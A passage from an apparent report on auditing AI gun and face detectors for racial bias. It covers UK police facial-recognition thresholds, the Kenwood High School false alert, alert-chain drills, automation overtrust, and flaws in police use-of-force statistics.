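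Mansfield's live tests covered thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64. At 0.56 the system recognized 94% of passes by people on the watchlist, but 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White participants set off false alerts, a significant imbalance. At 0.64 no participants set off false alerts, but the system recognized only 79% of passes. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher. To get enough false alerts to compare, the test used a watchlist of 178,000 photographs, about 20 times larger than any the police had used. With a list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people, or roughly four to six a day in the London crowds.

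The laboratory's 2025 report shows the trade-off most clearly. In this table, a search counts as a miss if the right photograph was in the database but was not among the two best candidates above the threshold.

| Threshold | Misses: Asian | Misses: Black | Misses: White | False matches: Asian | False matches: Black | False matches: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
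| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a setting of 0.90, the program makes no false matches, but it misses Black people six times as often as it misses Asian people. At 0.80, the miss rates are close, but the false match rates are far apart. An auditor who tested only one of these settings would overlook one of the two disparities.

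Reporting error rates by race alone also hides differences between women and men. At a setting of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is unreliable because the White rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which happens when all of a group's false matches come from one person. The difference of about 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15, is more reliable.

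A false match mainly endangers someone whose photograph is in the database, because police may treat that person as a suspect. The wrong candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for searches with the same demographic mix as arrests, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top candidates, while White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates.

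### How the police and the government responded

A higher threshold would have reduced these false matches. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

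We can't tell from that fall how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the false match rate from 32.6% to 0.2%, while the share of correct matches fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%. If pictures from real investigations gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But the laboratory's pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. Blurred security footage might score lower, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches.

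The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the results in December 2025. According to its *Summary* (2025), the program was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The ministry refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but it reported in the summary that, at the police's setting, the program found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. On the laboratory's pictures, this happened only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 4% of searches for Asian and Black people produced a false match. The "limited set of circumstances" may therefore have included the police's normal setting.

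The ministry announced that it had bought a new program and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and that police had reissued their guidance on checking matches by eye. The data protection regulator had learned of the bias only a week earlier, its deputy commissioner complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors reported in November 2026 that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

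The Home Office now plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using a system. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it calls the new program "highly accurate and without bias" and expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027. The evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Tested on the same 401 people, the program made no errors of either kind at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. That is much better than the old program, but by the rule of three, up to about 0.75% of people could still be prone to false matches. For Black people the limit is higher, at 2.7%, because only 111 were tested.

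The test database was also small, with about 180,000 photographs. The police database holds about 19 million, which gives a wrong face about 100 times as many chances to score highly. The highest wrong score in the test was 3051. It could be higher in use, which would shrink or eliminate the range without errors. At a much lower threshold of 2010, the new program's false match rates were 3.5% for White people, 6.3% for Asian people and 6.6% for Black people. The laboratory found that this difference was not significant (p = 0.088), but the interval for the gap between Black and White people runs from about −0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. The test supports the claim that the program made no errors on clear pictures at the recommended settings, but not the broader claim that it is "without bias".

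### When fairness measures conflict

Even a perfectly measured detector can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

false alarm rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the detector raises no false alarms or misses every threat. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 people from each group and misses 10% of those who are armed, and half of its alarms are correct.

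| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people | 200 | 100 |
| Armed people flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless people flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The alarms a guard responds to are equally likely to be correct for both groups. Yet a harmless member of group A is twice as likely to set one off, only because more of the other people in group A are armed. If the developer instead sets the false alarm rate at 1% for both groups and keeps the miss rate at 10%, precision becomes 65% for group A and 48% for group B, so alarms about group B are wrong more often.

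Equal precision matters to people who have set off an alarm, because it means they are equally likely to be innocent whatever their group. For a threat detector, though, it matters more to protect harmless people who walk past the camera. They should not face a higher risk of a false alarm because of what other members of their group do. Precision also depends on base rates, which may be unknown. Police find more weapons in groups they search more often, so counts of weapons found can overstate the difference between groups. An audit should therefore compare false alarm and miss rates first, and report precision together with the base rates used.

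### One threshold or several

The argument for a single threshold is simplest when a score is an accurate probability for every group. If a false alarm does the same harm to everyone, and so does a miss, the system should act at the same probability for everyone. A lower threshold for one group would then treat wrongful stops of its members as less important. A single threshold is also easy to explain and doesn't require data on anyone's race.

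Supporters of separate thresholds reply that the same score is often weaker evidence for one group than for another. In the Cognitec test, a wrong candidate scored above 0.80 far more often in searches for Black people than in searches for White people. If police raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 only for Black and Asian people, false matches would fall from 5.5% to 0.6% for Black people and from 4.0% to 0.2% for Asian people. But raising it to 0.85 for everyone would protect them just as well. The only benefit of separate thresholds would be that police missed fewer White suspects, 1.3% instead of 3.1%.

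Separate thresholds for each race would also be crude. Black men had a false match rate of only 0.4% at 0.80, and raising their threshold to 0.85 would increase the program's miss rate for them from 1.1% to 4.7%. Avoiding this would require a threshold for each combination of race and sex, and the software would have to guess both from a picture of an unknown person. People of mixed heritage would get whichever threshold matched the software's guess.

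Setting separate thresholds by race faces serious legal objections. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favorably because of race is direct discrimination, which a good purpose generally can't justify. A single threshold with unequal results is more likely to count as indirect discrimination, which is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the United States, a government agency that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that the measure is narrowly tailored to it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from using different cut-off scores by race in tests, though it doesn't cover gun detectors. An agency could not count on a court to accept a developer's argument that separate thresholds only correct a faulty instrument.

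A better program avoids much of this dispute, because when the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlap, as in the test of the Idemia program, one threshold can keep both error rates low for everyone. Until such a program is available, raising the threshold for everyone is the safer choice where false alarms do the most harm. The auditor should still calculate the thresholds that would equalize each error rate across groups, because they show how far apart the groups' scores are.

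### What to report

An audit should report enough detail for readers to repeat these calculations. The table below gives invented results for a gun detector that raises no alert when it runs out of time. The error rates include late answers. Every case shows a different person, and the cases are not matched. If the same person appeared in more than one picture, the table would also need to give the number of people, and the intervals would have to be wider. Each additional threshold or time limit needs its own table.

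Group B clearly has the higher false alarm rate here. The detector missed fewer armed people in group B, but the interval for that gap includes zero, so the true difference could be in either direction.

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Time limit | 400 ms | 400 ms | |
| Harmless cases | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| False alarms | 100 | 150 | |
| False alarm rate (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.6 to 2.4) | 3.0% (2.6 to 3.5) | 1.0 points (0.4 to 1.6) |
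| Armed cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Misses | 50 | 40 | |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 5.0% (3.8 to 6.5) | 4.0% (3.0 to 5.4) | −1.0 points (−2.8 to 0.8) |
| Late answers, all cases | 60 | 90 | |

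## Testing the people who receive the alarm

When a detector raises an alert, a guard may look at the picture and dismiss the alert, or pass it on to police officers who never see the picture. The sequence of machines and people between the first alarm and the final action is an alert chain. People near the end of the chain judge the threat after hearing someone else's judgment, so an auditor has to find out how that judgment affects their own.

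### Hearing about a person beforehand

Unlike players of the original shooter game, police officers often know something about a person before they see him. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) used The Guardian's database of police shootings to estimate that officers had received information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases. The dispatcher had told them whether the person was armed in 55%, and the person's race in 29%.

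The researchers added such messages to the game. For two seconds before each trial, players read a line such as "The suspect is a Black male" or "The suspect is an armed Black male". The stated race was always correct, but 75% of the men had guns when the message included the word "armed", and 25% did when it didn't. In each trial, players had 650 milliseconds to respond.

In the main comparison, 118 students each played 160 trials with messages and 160 without. Without messages, they shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 24.4% of armed Black men and 26.3% of armed White men. Neither racial gap was significant on its own, but the overall pattern of bias was (p = 0.028). With messages, the bias disappeared, and the difference in bias between the two conditions was significant (p < 0.001).

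The evidence for police officers is much weaker. Johnson and his colleagues randomly assigned 100 officers to play with or without messages. The officers' decisions showed no significant racial bias even without messages, so the messages had no established bias to remove. Using the diffusion model, the researchers did estimate a small bias without messages. Officers' starting point was closer to "shoot" for Black men by 3% of the distance between the boundaries. With messages this difference was no longer credible, but a direct comparison of the racial gap in starting points with and without race information found no credible change. With about 50 officers in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

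Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who learn a man's race in advance have time to control the association between Black men and violence. The experiment didn't test that explanation. Players may instead have paid less attention to a man's race when they already knew it.

The word "armed" had a much larger effect than race. The d′ and c values below come from the average error rates in the third experiment.

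| | Armed men not shot | Unarmed men shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students told "armed" | 18.9% | 29.2% | 1.43 | −0.17 |
| Students told only the race | 32.9% | 18.5% | 1.34 | 0.23 |
| Officers told "armed" | 14.5% | 21.7% | 1.84 | −0.14 |
| Officers told only the race | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.79 | 0.22 |

Officers were better than students at telling guns from harmless objects, but the message shifted both groups' criterion by nearly 0.4, more than the 0.27 gap between Black and White targets in Correll and colleagues' original experiment. Some of the shift came from the other message, which left out the word, so players could infer that the man was probably unarmed.

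Players had good reason to use the message. With three armed men for every unarmed one, these officers would have made the fewest errors with a criterion of about −0.60, so they relied on the word "armed" less than accuracy alone would justify. A school's alerts may be far less reliable. If only one alert in 100 is correct, an officer needs evidence about 300 times as strong to be as certain as after a message that is right three times out of four. Officers can adjust for this only if someone has told them how often the alerts are wrong.

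Extra time may not undo the effect of a wrong message. In the diffusion model, the word "armed" changed the drift rate, making guns look more like guns and harmless objects less clearly harmless. It also moved the starting point slightly away from "shoot", which surprised the researchers. To check the measure, they rewarded players for shooting in another experiment, and the starting point moved towards "shoot" as expected. They think the most likely explanation is that a warning makes people look for confirmation.

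### A wrong report about the object

In November 2014, a Cleveland police officer shot Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving at a park where the 12-year-old was playing with an airsoft pistol. A dispatcher had sent police there after a report that a Black male on the swings was pointing a gun at people. The caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass that on.

In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), the criminologist Paul Taylor tested how dispatch reports affect officers' decisions to shoot. In a simulator, 306 active officers heard a call about a possible trespasser and then met a man on screen who matched the description. According to a university press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), the man quickly pulled a phone from his pocket, and 28% of officers who had heard only the basic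 call shot him. The share was 62% among officers who had also heard that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6% among those who had heard that he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

Even with only 50 officers in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as 28% versus 62%. The correct report prevented most of the mistaken shots, but the release gives no figures for officers who were told about a phone and then faced a gun. A reassuring message could endanger those officers, so an auditor has to test that case too.

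Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to keep a first interpretation and overlook what contradicts it. Officers might also have trusted the report because dispatch reports are usually right. To separate these explanations, an auditor could tell some officers that nine out of ten such reports are wrong. If they still shoot as often, teaching them about false alarm rates will do little good, and bad reports will have to be stopped before they reach officers.

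Dispatchers' judgments also affect what officers record after seeing an incident. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites Gillooly's finding that officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a call about mental health or a public assault as high priority if the dispatch center had done so. Assigning a priority code is very different from deciding to shoot, but the finding suggests that a call's initial label can persist even after officers have seen the facts.

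An accurate message can therefore reduce bias, while a false one can lead even unbiased people to make errors. Suppose a detector wrongly sends police to 10 harmless people from group A and 30 from group B, and each of them quickly pulls out a phone. If the officers treat everyone alike and err as often as the officers in Taylor's study did after hearing about a gun, they would shoot about 6 people from group A and 19 from group B.

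It is safer for alerts to give a better description of the object, and of how certain anyone is about it, than to mention race. Johnson and colleagues' experiment is not enough reason to mention race, because its players saw one man at a time and never had to find a suspect. On the street, a racial description can lead officers to stop bystanders who match it, and several language models in the audit by Guey and colleagues changed a call's priority when the call described a man as Black.

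### The nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On October 20, 2025, police arrived at Kenwood High School 19 minutes after the alert and 17 minutes after it was cancelled, so nobody in the alert chain had to decide in under a second.

Omnilert's monitoring team was the first to see the picture of Taki Allen. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the team thought the image closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it within seconds. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that only the district's trained safety staff validate or cancel alerts, while other administrators receive them "for awareness purposes".

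The reviewers had cancelled the alert by 7:06, but the principal reported it at 7:17 to the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Three reviewers had dismissed the doubtful object, but the report called it a weapon, much like the wrong report in Taylor's experiment.

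Allen said that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty Doritos bag in his pocket. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students' complaint alleges that eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and that they handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." Another allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

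Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the mistake partly to how the alert appeared on a phone. The Banner reported that the principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators about trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

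Training may also have failed. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but received no attendance logs to confirm it. The district seemed unsure of the rules. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, and later said that administrators were supposed to contact the central security staff directly.

Those involved disagree about how understandable the first mistake was. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted not just to the bag but also to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun in the picture. Allen said that when police showed him the picture, it looked like a bag of chips. In a CNN report reproduced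 by the AI Incident Database, he described his pose as "two hands and one finger out".

Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy. An auditor who had it could settle much of this disagreement by showing it, mixed in with pictures of guns and harmless objects, to people who don't know the case. Some should have a few seconds to look at each picture, like the monitoring staff, and others as long as they want. If most people with enough time see no gun in Omnilert's image, its reviewers needed more time or better instructions. If most still see a gun, the reviewers made an understandable mistake and the district's staff did unusually well to catch it.

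The organizations mostly defended their own part in the response. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). The police said their officers had acted appropriately on the information they had. Even if both statements are true, the chain still sent armed officers to a student whom trained reviewers had already cleared. Testing each organization separately could miss a failure like this.

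The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that at least one of them will overlook the cancellation and call the police. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three recipients and 14% with fifteen. The inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts, and to have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they see the same thing.

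Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director, Jason Stoddard, said that the district had had no false positives and that "principals are not security experts". The district is also smaller, and his team sometimes traces an alert to a student with a toy gun, which another district might count as a false positive. When only a few people receive alerts, a real one could go unseen if they are busy.

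### The lawsuit and the finding of no bias

Allen and three other students sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law represents the students. According to its web page *Omnilert*, the complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the resource officer forwarded it. The complaint also alleges unlawful searches, inadequate procedures and negligence by Omnilert. According to the organization's press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The court has not ruled on these claims.

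The students want damages and an order barring the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers learn when a call began with a software alert. The lawyers are trying to win a case, but their proposals address what went wrong with the Kenwood alert, and a school district can test each one in a drill.

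The inspector general based the conclusion that the system "did not show any bias" only on the software's inputs. The reported findings include no false alarm or miss rates by race.

The conclusion also covered only the software. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, doubted that the technology works fairly on dark-skinned people, but he also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. The inspector general's explanation of the hand's position has no bearing on that second question. The principal, the monitoring staff and the responding officers may or may not each have reacted differently to a white student in the same pose. An auditor can test for such differences with a drill that changes only the person shown.

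### When crews trust a fast classification

A human check can add little protection when people have been trained to trust the machine. The American military learned this during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

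In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, apparently flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

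The crew had followed the rules. But the criteria for recognizing such missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, rather than just the threats expected from Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew couldn't get information that might have identified the aircraft. A person had to approve the shot, but had almost no information to base that decision on except the system's own classification.

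The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot operations in 2005. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny false alarm rate could lead to deaths, for the same reason that most gun alerts in a school are false.

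More control helps only if people use it to disagree. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to recall how a given picture had been marked, and a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but in most cases participants reversed their answer when it did. For example, if a robot disagreed at random with half of a person's answers, and the person gave way on 60% of those disagreements, their accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%.

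The participants were civilians who knew the task was a simulation, so trained reviewers may be harder to sway. People also differ in how they use AI help. Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were useful, and people who tended to accept wrong advice used the help differently from those who didn't. A team's average can therefore hide a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

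An auditor can measure this reliance by having each reviewer judge some pictures with the machine's score and others without it. Suppose reviewers call 10% of harmless objects guns when they see no score, and 30% when the screen shows "90% probability of a gun". The score is then making them worse at rejecting false alarms, which is their only job. If the Kenwood alert carried a figure of 90%, as alleged in the lawsuit, reviewers needed to know that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district needed a police response. Hiding the score until the reviewer has answered is an inexpensive remedy to try.

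### Running the drills

No drill should send armed officers to people who don't know it is a drill. The auditor should use adult volunteers, warn the dispatch center and the precinct, keep real weapons out of the building, and agree on a phrase that stops the drill. The officers' final decision, whether to shoot, should be tested in a simulator.

An auditor can test reviewers during ordinary shifts if the reviewers have agreed to receive occasional test alerts. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The software must keep test alerts from reaching anyone outside the exercise, and the auditor should check that it does before the test begins.

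Each part of the chain needs different cases:

- Monitoring staff and school reviewers judge pictures of guns and of harmless objects. The pictures come from matched pairs, so that some reviewers see a member of group A and others see a member of group B in the same pose. Nobody sees both, because the repetition would give the purpose away.
- Principals and other recipients get false alerts that the auditor cancels after different delays, for example before they open the message, while they are watching the video, and after they have picked up the phone.
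- Dispatchers receive reports of alerts that are active, cancelled or still under review, some of them from a caller who has only a screenshot.
- Officers in a simulator hear different versions of the same report. One might mention a person with a gun, another an object that software flagged and nobody has confirmed, and a third an alert that reviewers have cancelled. The person on screen then produces a gun or a phone.

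The test cases at every stage have to include real guns. Otherwise, a chain that cancelled every alert would get a perfect score, and people who knew that all test alerts were false would soon stop looking.

Some drills should take place in the evening, like the Kenwood incident, in which the resource officer passed the report to a precinct that had not reviewed the picture. Recipients should use their own phones, because a cancellation that is obvious on a desktop screen in a training room may be invisible on a small screen showing an enlarged hand.

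The log should record when the object became visible and when each person received the alert, opened it, decided and passed it on. It should separately record when a cancellation was sent and when each recipient read it. At Kenwood the reviewers took at most two minutes, but eleven minutes later the principal still hadn't noticed their answer. The auditor should also follow alerts that leave the system as phone calls or screenshots, because a cancellation inside the app can't reach someone who is acting on a copy.

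The most important result is the final action, such as no response, a guard walking over, a search or officers drawing their guns. These invented results come from 200 false alerts about members of each group, some of which were replayed through the later stages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts injected | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewers wrongly confirm a gun | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Reviewers cancel | 190 | 180 |
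| Someone overlooks the cancellation and calls the police | 19 (10%) | 18 (10%) |
| Police called | 29 (14.5%) | 38 (19%) |

The reviewers wrongly confirm twice as many alerts about group B as about group A, but most of the unnecessary calls come from overlooked cancellations, which affect both groups equally. If a better app cut the rate of overlooked cancellations from 10% to 1%, about 12 unnecessary calls would remain for group A and 22 for group B. Both groups would be safer, but the ratio of group B's unnecessary calls to group A's would grow from 1.3 to 1.8, and the reviewers' unequal errors would become the main problem.

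The detector's errors multiply these. If it raises 100 false alerts about group A and 200 about group B, the chain in the table would produce about 15 police calls for group A and 38 for group B. An audit of the software alone would find twice as many false alerts for group B, but harmless people in that group would face more than two and a half times as many police calls.

Few districts could run enough full drills to find such differences. Detecting a gap between a 10% and a 20% rate of police calls takes about 200 false alerts per group, or 400 drills for two groups. It is more practical to collect hundreds of judgments at each stage, where a reviewer can assess a picture in seconds, and to use perhaps 20 full drills to check the connections between stages. The analysis of each stage should account for similarities among one reviewer's answers and among repeated pictures of one person.

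Twenty successful cancellation drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. But even one failure can reveal a path nobody knew about, such as a principal who has a screenshot and a resource officer's number. The district should close that path and repeat the drill. It should also repeat the drill whenever it changes the app, the list of recipients or the rules for evenings and weekends.

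## Auditing a system already in use

Tests and drills use cases that an auditor has chosen. Once a detector is running in a school, it also builds up a log of real alerts. This log is not enough for an audit, though officials may be tempted to treat it as one, because it covers only the people the detector flagged. To calculate error rates, an auditor also has to find out about the people it didn't flag.

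### What the log leaves out

If a log records the time, the camera, the score, the software version and what the object turned out to be, an auditor can see which cameras raise the most false alarms, how long reviewers take, and whether an update changed the number of alerts. Precision is also easy to calculate. The two error rates are harder to calculate because the log usually contains only true and false alarms, not the threats the system missed or the harmless objects it correctly ignored.

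| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Hit: in the log | Miss: usually unrecorded |
| Harmless object | False alarm: in the log | Correct rejection: usually unrecorded |

A detector can raise the same number of false alarms about two groups but at different rates. If a school's log contains 60 false alarms about each group, but members of group A walked past the cameras 60,000 times and members of group B 20,000 times, the false alarm rates are 0.1% for group A and 0.3% for group B.

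A missed gun tends to come to light only when somebody finds it another way. In October 2026 a student brought a loaded gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan. The district said that its weapon detection system did not go off, and it disputed a key detail in the police report (Escalante and White, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*). An auditor would first check whether the gun passed through the detector, because a gun brought in through a side door would not count as a miss.

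Success stories also leave out the number of weapons that got through. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new weapons detection system at Upper Darby schools found brass knuckles* (2024) reported that scanners made by Evolv, an American company, also found a knife on their first day in use. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Those finds may have prevented serious harm, but nobody can calculate a miss rate without that number.

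### How police records misled researchers

Police write reports about the people they stop, arrest or shoot, but rarely about the people they see and leave alone. Researchers who study police shootings have argued over this gap in the records for a decade.

The economist Roland Fryer tried to fill part of the gap in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016). He collected 1,316 incidents in which officers in ten cities and counties had fired at someone. These incidents could not show how often officers hold fire, so he asked the Houston police for similar reports on all their arrests. The police estimated that this would take 375 years. His team instead drew a random sample from five kinds of arrest in which lethal force was more likely to be justified, such as assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. Coding each report took 30 to 45 minutes.

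After accounting for the circumstances, Fryer estimated that Houston police were 27.4% less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. He found a different pattern for milder force. In about five million stops in New York City, Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than White people to experience some kind of force. After accounting for 125 other factors, the odds of this were still 18% higher for Black people and 12% higher for Hispanic people.

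Fryer stressed that these results applied only once an encounter had taken place, and that officers who write the reports may have reason to distort them. An invented example shows why the first limit matters so much. Police stop threats and harmless people from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless people stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Force against threats | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
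| Force against harmless people | 10 (10%) | 45 (15%) |
| Force per stop | 60 of 200 (30%) | 95 of 400 (24%) |

Police stop three times as many harmless people from group B as from group A, and are more likely to use force against each one. But the extra stops of harmless people lower group B's average force per stop, so by that measure police seem to treat group B more gently than group A.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that much of the research on police bias has this flaw. Adding more control variables doesn't remove it, because race has already influenced who is in the records. They derived a correction, which in the terms of the example is

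extra force per stop of group B = gap in force per stop + discriminatory share of group B's stops × force per stop in group A

A discriminatory stop is one that police would not have made if the person had belonged to group A. Without the stop, that person would have faced no force. If we simply compare how often police use force in stops of each group, we assume instead that the person would still have been stopped and would have faced force as often as stopped members of group A do.

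Suppose police saw 10,000 people from each group, and the two groups behaved alike. Then 200 of the 400 stops of group B were discriminatory, and the extra force against group B is −6.25 + 0.5 × 30 = 8.75 percentage points. Over 400 stops, that is 35 uses of force, which equals the difference between group B's 95 and group A's 60. The stop records would be identical if police had instead seen 20,000 people from group B, but they would then have used force on 0.48% of group B, compared with 0.60% of group A.

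Knox and colleagues applied their correction to the New York stops, taking the share of stops that were discriminatory from two earlier studies. One compared stops with past arrests in each racial group and implied a share of 32% for Black people. The other compared how often stops turned up evidence of a crime and implied at least 34%. Using the 32% figure, Knox and colleagues estimated that 39% of the force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if those people had been White. Without the correction, the estimate was 10%. They also found that Fryer's analysis of batons and pepper spray had left out every stop in which officers used only milder force, and so discarded 99.8% of all uses of force.

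The 39% estimate is much less certain than the existence of the flaw it corrects. It depends on the assumed share of discriminatory stops, and it assumes that police never stop a White person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass. It also assumes that police meet each group in comparable situations, after accounting for recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this without data on people who were not stopped. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set the share for Black people at 35% in one table, but that the error did not change the conclusions.

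Their reanalysis covered milder force in New York, so it doesn't show that Fryer's Houston result is wrong. The same mechanism could affect that result, though, because officers have some choice about whether to charge a person with resisting arrest. If they use that charge more readily against Black people, the Houston sample contains more mild cases involving Black suspects, which makes the share of Black suspects who were shot at look lower.

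Other researchers have compared shootings with the number of residents instead of stops. *A Multi-Level Bayesian Analysis of Racial Bias in Police Shootings* (Ross, 2015) used a list of shootings from 2011 to 2014 that volunteers compiled. In a typical county, Black residents were 3.49 times as likely as White residents to be unarmed and shot by police (95% interval 1.77 to 6.04). For Miami-Dade County in Florida, the estimate was about 23, but with an interval from 6 to 88.

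Counting residents includes the people police never stopped, but it measures exposure to police only roughly. Some people have far more contact with police than others, and Knox and colleagues point out that police often stop people who live elsewhere. Ross found no link between a county's racial gap and its crime rates, but warned that county figures are too coarse to separate the causes.

Fryer's and Ross's results can both be right. *Resolution of apparent paradoxes in the race-specific frequency of use-of-force* (Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath, 2018) explains that if police have many unjustified encounters with Black people, force per encounter can look biased against White people while force per resident is higher for Black people. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) calls an unjustified direct effect of race a bias, and any effect of race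 that passes through a bias a disparity. An officer who treats everybody alike after a stop shows no bias in using force, but the result is still a disparity if race influenced who was stopped.

The worst mistake in this dispute came from a 2019 analysis of fatal police shootings by David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and three colleagues, which reported no overall evidence of bias against Black or Hispanic people. (Johnson and Cesario also worked on the Milwaukee simulator study.) Everyone in the data had been killed, so the analysis had no denominator. It could show the race of the people killed but not the risk of being killed.

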